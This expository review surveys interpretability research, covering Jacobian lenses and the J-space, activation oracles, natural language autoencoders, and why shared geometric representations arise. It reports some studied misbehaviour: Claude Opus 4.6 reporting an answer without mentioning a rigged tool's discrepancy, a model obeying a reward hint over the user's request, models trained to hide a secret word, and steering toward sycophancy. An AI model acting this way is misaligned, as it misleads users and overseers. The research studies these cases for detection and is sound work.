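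The logit lens works fairly well in late layers, where the activation is already close to its final form. It does worse in early layers because the same direction can mean different things in different layers. Suppose activations have two entries, the unembedding column for "spider" is (0, 1), and a middle layer represents spiders with the direction (1, 0). If later layers add 0.8 times the first entry to the second, the activation (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.8), and "spider" gets a score of 0.8. The logit lens skips those layers and gives "spider" a score of zero.

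The tuned lens is meant to correct for this with a linear map for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final output. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer instead of showing the steps that lead there. A map trained this way learns what usually follows from a concept, including conclusions the model hasn't reached yet.

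### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, also uses one linear map per layer, but derives it from the effects of small changes:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a table, called a Jacobian matrix, of how much each entry of the final activation changes when an entry of the earlier one changes slightly. In the spider example, its rows are (1, 0) and (0.8, 1). The average covers all pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. To read an activation h, researchers compute

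lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each token also has its own direction at each layer, given by a row of W_U J_ℓ. In the example, the direction for "spider" is (0.8, 1), and its dot product with (1, 0) is 0.8, the score that the logit lens missed.

On a single prompt, the derivative reflects both what a concept generally makes the model likely to say and how that prompt uses the concept. In a question about legs, slightly strengthening the representation of "spider" may mainly raise the score of "8". Other prompts use the concept differently, so averaging the derivative over many prompts weakens such effects and leaves the general tendency to say "spider".

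Including later positions matters because models often retrieve information before they use it. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, gives an example in an invited review on LessWrong, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word there. He notes that versions of the lens that ignored later positions were only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests.

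Some readouts contain words that appear in neither the input nor the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "ERROR" appeared when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the steps in order. The number 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, followed slightly later by 42 and near the end by 49. The researchers can't make sense of other readouts, and don't know whether these are noise or concepts without a one-token name.

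### The J-space

Only a few of the lens's word vectors are strongly active at any one position and layer. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all sums of a few word vectors, usually at most 25, each multiplied by a positive number.

Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its points, but the sum of two points in the J-space may require up to 50 word vectors, more than the limit allows. For example, in a plane with word vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8) and a limit of one vector, the J-space is three rays from the origin. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum, (1, 1). Without the limit, the definition would be useless, because there are more word vectors than dimensions and their combinations could fill the whole space.

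Researchers split an activation by searching for the nearest point in the J-space and treating the difference as the part outside it. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. Typically, about 25 word vectors were active at once, but several often belonged to one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those read so far appeared in the readouts at any point. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 on the list appeared after Claude had read the first few, including animals it had not read yet.

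In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, they contain concepts that persist from one token to the next, and after that they mainly show the next token. The J-lens itself may cause the early noise. *R-lens* presents a variant that computes the derivatives differently and gives clearer readouts in earlier layers, including concepts that the J-lens misses.

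An experiment that didn't use the lens suggests that something does change in the model about 38% of the way through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. As the proportions changed, the activation in early layers moved gradually from one country to the other, but from about 38% onwards it switched abruptly.

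### Swapping a step the model never writes

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" appears in the readouts of Sonnet 4.5's middle layers but not in the prompt or the answer. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors each activation contained, then swapped the two amounts, leaving everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

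In 50 such two-step questions, the expected new answer ranked first after the swap in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lens selects directions for their effect on output, so an output of "ant" after adding the "ant" vector would be unsurprising. The model's actual output, "6", is more informative because that vector was not chosen to promote it.

Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the animal to compute the answer. If the animal swap had worked only because the "ant" vector contained a trace of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

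The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They found a direction for each hidden concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept in different ways. The part of this direction inside the J-space typically made up 10% to 15% of its variance. Across 90 questions, swapping only that part produced the new answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers held the concept's J-space readings at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of trials, so most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through the J-space in later layers.

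A single swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout, as with number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number words don't match the directions the model uses for numbers.

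### What the model can do without it

The model doesn't need the J-space for everything. When it read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, interprets this to mean that the model uses the same fact through two routes and the swap disrupts only one of them.

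The lens can miss information, so an empty readout is no evidence that the model lacks it or isn't using it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, predicts line breaks by tracking a character count along a curve. But when Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the readouts, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

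For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the ten tokens the model was most likely to output next, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop it from saying its answer. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Performance on translation, summarising, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

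The researchers describe this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. The results also fit a simpler description, in which the model can still choose among answers it is given but struggles to produce content it has to infer. Performance fell on trivia questions, which may need only one step of recall, but not on multiple-choice questions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. The ablation reduced performance on mathematics problems less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

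### Noise and missing concepts

Nanda accepts that models have a kind of working memory, which stores intermediate results for many later computations to use. He finds the swaps and the ordered steps in arithmetic hard to explain otherwise. But he thinks the J-space only approximates this memory, and he expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. These errors should matter more for interventions than for reading, because an imperfect vector removes only part of a concept and also changes other things.

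The most obvious limitation of the lens is its vocabulary. It has one vector per token, so "prompt injection" can appear only as "prompt" and "injection". Nanda's team found a possible example of a concept this limitation can hide when it replicated the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases. In these preliminary results, tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared when the model processed ambiguous sentences, and steering against them made the model worse at working out the context. The lens could not have shown that phrase in a model with a mainly English vocabulary, which would have no single token for it.

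A ranked list also doesn't show how its words relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear together, the reader has to guess that the spider has eight legs.

Replications have had mixed results. The Qwen team reproduced several of the main findings with a lens computed from only 25 prompts. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post on GPT-2, reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 hardly changed this. Given the Qwen result, a shortage of prompts is unlikely to be the reason. GPT-2 is much smaller and may do little of the multi-step computation that the lens is meant to reveal.

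In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. They explain that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. To reduce this noise, they group similar activations, compute a separate Jacobian for each group, and combine the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readouts. They also adopt the R-lens's method of computing derivatives and filter out spurious tokens. The result is still one linear map per layer. In their preliminary tests, the J++ lens showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. However, it still describes an activation one token at a time.

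### A workspace like the brain's?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of how people become aware of information. According to the theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work in parallel, outside awareness. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to all these processes at once, including those that produce speech.

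Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, find close parallels between the theory's workspace and the J-space in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The model can report what is in the J-space and use it for many tasks, the J-space has limited capacity, and routine processing bypasses it. The model's weights also fit the comparison, since MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions.

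They also point out major differences between the brain and the model. The brain sustains its workspace through loops between regions, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers once per token. The J-space is a set of directions across ordinary neurons, while the theory predicts specialised workspace neurons. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events. In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache at first found no evidence of this in the model, and the experiment with blended countries was a partial response.

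In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for reasoning and report, and they think the evidence for this is strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They find this plausible but unproven, because the lens selects vectors that influence later words, and such vectors could have wide influence for unrelated reasons. The strongest claim adds the specialised modules and global broadcasting that the theory describes. They also distinguish availability for reasoning and report from subjective experience, and are very uncertain whether language models have subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache expect that distinction to disappear once science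 explains how the brain processes conscious information.

For interpreting activations, less depends on the analogy. Nanda considers the J-space important whether or not it resembles a global workspace.

### Activation oracles

A language model trained to read activations can answer in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of models to answer questions about the original's activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add an activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

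new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Scaling v to the length of h gives the two equal weight. The oracle then answers a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?"

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answered questions about instructions that the original model had received, such as what tone to adopt. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it was given, a task that requires no labels.

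Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Across three tests involving secrets, it beat every earlier method based on activations. In two of them, it also matched or beat the best method without access to activations.

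An oracle that can reconstruct the text from the activations can answer from that text, without revealing anything else about the model. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave them only "My name is" and a person's name. The text didn't contain the person's favourite food, so an oracle had to get it from what the model had learned. Oracles for three open models answered such questions correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The fine-tuned open models answered open-ended questions about these facts with over 80% accuracy, so their oracles recovered only a small part of what the models had learned.

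*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still describes text reconstruction as a serious problem for evaluation. It also finds faults in two of the three training tasks and proposes using better training conversations and activations from several layers at once.

Oracles also often guess, giving a definite answer when the activation provides little basis for one, because they are trained to answer but not to express doubt. An oracle's answer also doesn't show how the oracle reached it.

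### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits what researchers can train them on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by translating in both directions. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. A second copy, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises

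loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to better reconstructions earn a higher reward.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, and they penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from ordinary language. The reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this first stage, and 60% to 80% after full training. As with SAEs, a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the parts it was built from are right.

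The two copies could, for example, develop a code that means something different to a human reader. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

They also edited descriptions to test whether this changed the model's behaviour. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two resulting activations. About half the time, the ending of the model's new line matched the edited description, for example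 "a ferocious mouse".

A second edit is more convincing because the edited text didn't contain the new answer. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering along the difference made odd numbers more common, with a larger effect than a random vector had.

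The descriptions nevertheless contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The training makes such errors likely, because a false detail that fits the topic can still lead the reconstructor close to the right activation. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true ones harmed the reconstruction most on average. Deleting false claims related to the topic did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones, so some false details were useful to the reconstructor. The differences were too noisy to show which individual claims were false.

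Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and claims that recur at several tokens more than claims that appear once. Both rules are based on claims about the input text, which anyone can check. It is unknown how well the rules work for claims about the model's reasoning or intentions.

The researchers look for independent evidence for those claims. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of 491, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and they mentioned deception when it reported the result. A separate method that traces the influence of SAE latents confirmed that the model had already computed 491 and relied on it more than on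 the tool's result. This doesn't settle whether the references to deception mean that the model intended to deceive or that it had registered the mismatch. The researchers favour the second reading because the references appeared only when the model reported its answer.

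## Why do these shapes arise, and do different models share them?

GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B all place the months on a circle, although different organisations trained them on different text. Nobody designed the circle, so the training task, the text or the transformer architecture must favour it. Several theories try to explain such shapes. A theory deserves more credit if it predicts a shape before anyone has looked for it, because researchers can adjust a theory to fit a shape they already know.

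### Directions from next-word prediction

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation for the parallel offsets between word pairs such as king–queen and man–woman. In the paper's simplified picture of language, every word is a unique combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not its gender.

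Part of the explanation comes from contexts that leave gender open. If gender is independent of the other concepts, a well-trained model should give the same odds of "queen" over "king" as of "woman" over "man" in such a context. These odds depend on the dot product of the context's activation with the difference between the two words' vectors, so queen − king and woman − man must have the same dot product with every such activation. These two vectors can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to those activations.

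The rest comes from contexts that determine gender, where the wrong word should have a probability of zero. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, but the wrong word's probability approaches zero as the gap between the two words' scores grows. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, therefore keeps lengthening the difference between the two words' vectors. These changes come from the same context activations for every word pair, so they eventually outweigh the random starting values and make all the differences point the same way. Jiang and colleagues proved this for a simplified loss and one concept at a time.

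In simulations with three to seven concepts, the difference vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, even when the concepts were not independent. The theory explained parallel offsets after the fact, since researchers had known about them since 2013. It also made a newer prediction that contexts differing in a concept should differ along the same direction as words differing in it. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish sentences aligned better with the vectors for related translation concepts than with those for unrelated concepts, but much less closely than in the simulations. Like Park and colleagues' theory, this one covers only the model's last step.

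### Why months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive circles and other curves from how often pairs of words occur near each other. They compare this frequency with what chance would produce:

M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. M is positive for words that appear together more often than chance would predict and negative for words that appear together less often. Methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate M.

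In Wikipedia, M for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January goes with February about as well as June goes with July. If C(k) is the value for months k apart, it repeats every 12 months and is the same forwards and backwards, so it is a sum of cosine waves:

C(k) = a₀ + a₁ cos(2πk/12) + a₂ cos(4πk/12) + …

Each month n now needs a vector wₙ such that the dot product of any two months' vectors is C of the distance between them. As with the line-break curves, dot products on a circle give the cosine of the angle between two points, so each wave needs one circle. If none of the a's is negative, these coordinates work:

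wₙ = (√a₀, √a₁ cos(2πn/12), √a₁ sin(2πn/12), √a₂ cos(4πn/12), √a₂ sin(4πn/12), …)

The second and third coordinates place the months in order around a circle. Any other set of vectors with the same dot products is the same arrangement, rotated or reflected.

Suppose C is 1 for a month with itself, 0.87 for neighbouring months, 0 for months three apart and −1 for months six apart. A single wave with a₁ = 1 fits these values, and the months form a circle. In real text, C falls off roughly exponentially with distance, which adds faster waves with smaller amplitudes. The slowest wave has the largest amplitude, so a plot of the two main directions still shows a circle, and the faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. Years don't repeat, so their curve is open, but it is also made up of waves.

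The theory also made new predictions beyond the circle, which was already known. When Karkada and colleagues plotted the vectors for years along pairs of main directions, they found the predicted Lissajous curves, which a point traces when it swings at different rates in two directions. They had used the text, not the vectors, to estimate how fast C falls off. They also predicted how quickly a linear probe's error in reading the year would shrink as the probe used more directions. The probe approximates a straight line by adding up waves, which helps explain why Gurnee and Tegmark could read dates linearly even though the dates lie on a curve. The predicted shapes also matched activations in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

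When the researchers set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, 1,000-dimensional word vectors still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, so how often they appear with each month carries the same information about the order. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, but adding number words was not.

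This account fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 has a circle of months but can hardly do calendar arithmetic. A model can acquire the circle from word statistics without needing it for any calculation. However, the proofs cover only static word vectors. In these, "May" is out of place among the months because "may" is also a verb. Gemma can use context to tell the month from the verb, but the theory doesn't explain how.

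*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. For example, if the co-occurrence of two stars depended only on the angle between them in the sky, their vectors would follow the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The paper uses this to explain a spherical map of celestial objects that other researchers had found in language models.

### When overlap between features helps

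The toy model of superposition treats overlap between features as noise. *Toy Models of Superposition* reported that correlated features sometimes merge into one, but gave no general theory of such cases. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap between correlated features can be useful.

Suppose two words always occur together. A model can represent both with vectors of length 0.71 in the same direction. The reading for each word is then the correct value of 1, with 0.5 coming from its own vector and 0.5 from the other's. The squared lengths of these vectors add up to 1, compared with 2 for two perpendicular vectors of length 1. Weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large weights, therefore favours the shared direction.

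Prieto and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage, then trained a network to compress this list and rebuild it. "December" and "Christmas" got overlapping directions, so when both appeared, each helped the network recover the other. When all the months appeared together, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled out. In 81% of the test passages that mentioned "Beatles", the other words helped the network recover that word. The ReLU still removed false positives in passages about similar topics.

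The months formed a circle here too, but the circle depended on how much the network had to compress. In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features correlated in a ring, networks with fewer than 6 dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with 6 to 10 dimensions mostly arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and networks with 12 made them perpendicular. The month circle also faded as the text network grew, while Roman numerals stayed in order up to larger network sizes.

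In Karkada and colleagues' theory, by contrast, the circle persists however many dimensions there are. The results differ because the training tasks differ. Word vectors have to reproduce the relations between words, whereas Prieto and colleagues' network only has to recover each word, which perpendicular directions do best if there are enough dimensions. Language models do both to some extent. Circles still appear in language models with thousands of dimensions, but this doesn't show which explanation applies, because even those models have far more words than dimensions.

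Some shapes arise without any correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the direction from one American city to another, such as from Denver to Seattle. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any others. The network still learned a map, from which a linear probe could predict the coordinates of cities outside the probe's training data with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the dimensions that encoded the map lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. Here, the coordinates made the task easier. A circle in a language model could therefore reflect word statistics, a calculation the model performs, or both, and we can't tell which from its shape alone.

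### A fractal predicted in advance

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, made the most striking advance prediction. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, artificial processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens. To predict the next one as well as possible, the observer has to keep track of how likely each hidden state is. These probabilities are the observer's belief state, and each new token x updates them:

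new η = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

Here η is the list of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each current state, the probability of emitting x and moving to each state. Suppose there are two hidden states, η is (0.5, 0.5), and the table for token A has the rows (0.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2). Multiplying η by the table gives (0.35, 0.15), and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.7, 0.3), so seeing an A raises the probability of the first state from 0.5 to 0.7.

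With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. In one process that Shai and colleagues used, each of three tokens maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy within it. Repeating this puts copies inside copies, and the beliefs form a fractal. The researchers could compute this fractal from the process alone, before looking at any activations.

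They then used linear regression to look for a plane in the transformer's 64-dimensional final activations that matched the beliefs, and found a close match to the fractal. When they fitted the regression on only 20% of the data, the fractal was still clear in the rest. Shuffling which belief went with which input made the regression place every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

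In another process, many different beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between their representations in the transformer, while distances between next-token predictions explained 31%. The transformer therefore kept information that matters only for predicting later tokens. For this process, the pattern appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all layers.

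The theory identifies which distinctions an ideal predictor has to keep, but it doesn't imply that a network has to store them linearly. A transformer built by hand solves the second task without storing them linearly. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found a different fractal after attention but before the MLP, which the original theory had not predicted. The paper attributes this fractal to the way attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens and gives distant ones less weight.

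These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model could store only a compressed version. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the transformers use the beliefs they represent. Sarfati and colleagues' results are more relevant to ordinary language models. They found curves in Llama for the mean and spread of a list of numbers, and similar curves appeared in several other models. But they found these curves by examining activations, without first deriving their shape.

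### How to compare two models

To compare two models, researchers run both on the same items and compare how the items relate to each other within each model. They can't compare the models' vectors entry by entry, because the models may have different numbers of dimensions and their axes are arbitrary.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all the relations at once. Researchers subtract each model's average activation, then make a table of the dot products between every pair of items. If K is one model's table and L the other's, the usual version is

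CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. Rotating a model's space or rescaling it evenly doesn't change the result.

Mutual k-nearest neighbours compares only local relations. If Monday's two nearest neighbours are Tuesday and Sunday in one model, and Tuesday and Friday in the other, the overlap for Monday is one half. The score is the average overlap across items, regardless of how far away the neighbours are.

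### Plato and Aristotle

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Part of their evidence was that similarity scores between language and vision models rose with the models' capability.

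*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of this rise comes from how researchers measure similarity. Even unrelated sets of activations have a CKA above zero, and this baseline grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

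To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which text went with which image and searched for the best pair of layers each time. They set zero at the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If that level is 0.5, a real score of 0.6 is calibrated to (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images with matching text. Calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. As capability rose, the models in a pair had more neighbours in common, but the distances between items did not become more alike. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that representations converge only in local neighbourhoods.

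You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA is global and depends on numerical values, while the neighbour score is local and ignores them. They added a global measure that connects all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links (a minimum spanning tree) and counts the links that both trees share, regardless of their length. After calibration, this overlap also tended to rise with capability. When they also required the lengths of shared links or the distances to shared neighbours to match, agreement weakened both locally and globally.

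The evidence therefore better supports the claim that capable models increasingly represent the same things as related, but that the distances between those things match much less closely across models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by arranging the measures in a lattice of weaker and stronger criteria. The Platonic hypothesis claims that models match on the strongest criterion, but its evidence comes from overlap between neighbours, which is one of the weakest.

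### Do models share the effects of context?

Comparisons between language models alone show closer agreement. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studied 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers placed words in prompts that emphasised different aspects of meaning, such as "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of" followed by the word. When they compared layers at the same relative depth, CKA stayed above 0.7 for most of the model pairs they plotted. This doesn't contradict the findings of Gröger and colleagues, because they compared language models with vision models and asked whether agreement grows with capability.

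Hu and colleagues mainly wanted to know how context changes a word's activation. For about 1,000 words, they subtracted the word's activation in a neutral prompt from its activation in one of the other prompts. The main direction of these shifts accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variation, and the shifts of abstract words varied more in direction than those of concrete words.

They then tested whether the pattern of shifts in one model could predict shifts in another. To predict how "harbour" shifts in Llama, for example, they would find the words that shift similarly to it in Qwen. They would then average those words' shifts in Llama, giving more weight to the more similar words and leaving out Llama's own shift for "harbour". The predictions captured some of the size and direction of the real shifts in three target models, while predictions with shuffled weights captured almost none.

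The models' representations were more similar to each other than to those of word2vec or GloVe, and scrambling the contexts reduced the similarity. Simple word co-occurrence therefore explains only part of what the models share. They may still have learned the rest from more complex patterns in similar texts.

Models whose shifts were more similar to those of the largest Qwen model tended to score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (a correlation of 0.78). Similarity was less correlated with model size (0.31). But some of the models compared were smaller Qwen models, and Hu and colleagues note that more capable models may also have had better training data.

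### Data, architecture or the world?

Models might share a geometry because they learned from similar data, because they have similar designs, or because the world has a structure that any good predictor needs to capture. Comparing the 23 models does little to separate these explanations, because all are transformers and their training texts probably overlap. The set also contains fewer than 23 independent cases, because some of the models are closely related. Mistral made three of them by cutting down a larger model in the same set and training the smaller versions to imitate it, and both Gemma models learned partly from a larger model.

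The circle of months also appears in static word vectors, which have no layers, so it doesn't require a shared architecture. Shai and colleagues cite work that found the belief geometry in recurrent networks, an older design that processes tokens one at a time. But the fractal in the middle of the transformer depends on how attention works, so architecture may matter more for intermediate steps than for the information a network ends up with.

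Data and the world are harder to separate, because text reflects the world. Months form a circle in word statistics because the seasons affect what people do and write about. But where text distorts the world, word vectors reflect the distortion. In Karkada and colleagues' word vectors, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at unusual length.

Agreement between language and vision models is better evidence of structure in the world, because some of the vision models learned from images without captions. But people choose what to photograph, so image collections and texts may reflect the same human interests. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the models share. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction for which people have no adequate concept.

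## How far does knowing the geometry help to predict or change behaviour?

GPT-2 arranges the months in a circle but can hardly do calendar arithmetic, so the shape of a representation may reveal little about what a model does. A geometric account passes a stricter test if it helps people predict a model's behaviour or change it as they intend. Personality traits and emotions are good test cases because they affect whole conversations, not just the next word.

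### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) explains that the model answers questions under an instruction to show the trait, and again under an instruction not to. Researchers average the residual stream over each answer, and the persona vector is the difference between the two sets' means.

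Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits on two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. The table gives the average gain from the strongest steering, across all the layers they tried.

| Kind of trait | Number of traits | Gain, Qwen3-8B | Gain, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and personality | 19 (18 in gpt-oss-20b) | 21.4 | 11.3 |
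| Manner of a clinician | 17 | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| Manner of a primary school teacher | 8 | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Conduct as an agent | 9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The gains for agents' traits, such as resourcefulness, were small because both models already scored at least 70 on all nine without steering, which left little room for improvement. The largest gains were for traits that the models don't normally show, such as exaggeration, making things up and sycophancy. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable. Six of those seven were defaults in both models, while none of the ten undesirable traits was. Steering therefore mostly brought out behaviour that training had discouraged or left unused.

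The method works better on some models than on others. Of the style and personality traits, 16 responded to steering in Qwen3-8B but only 7 did in gpt-oss-20b. gpt-oss-20b also produced the scores, although Zeng and colleagues found that another judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave similar results on three traits.

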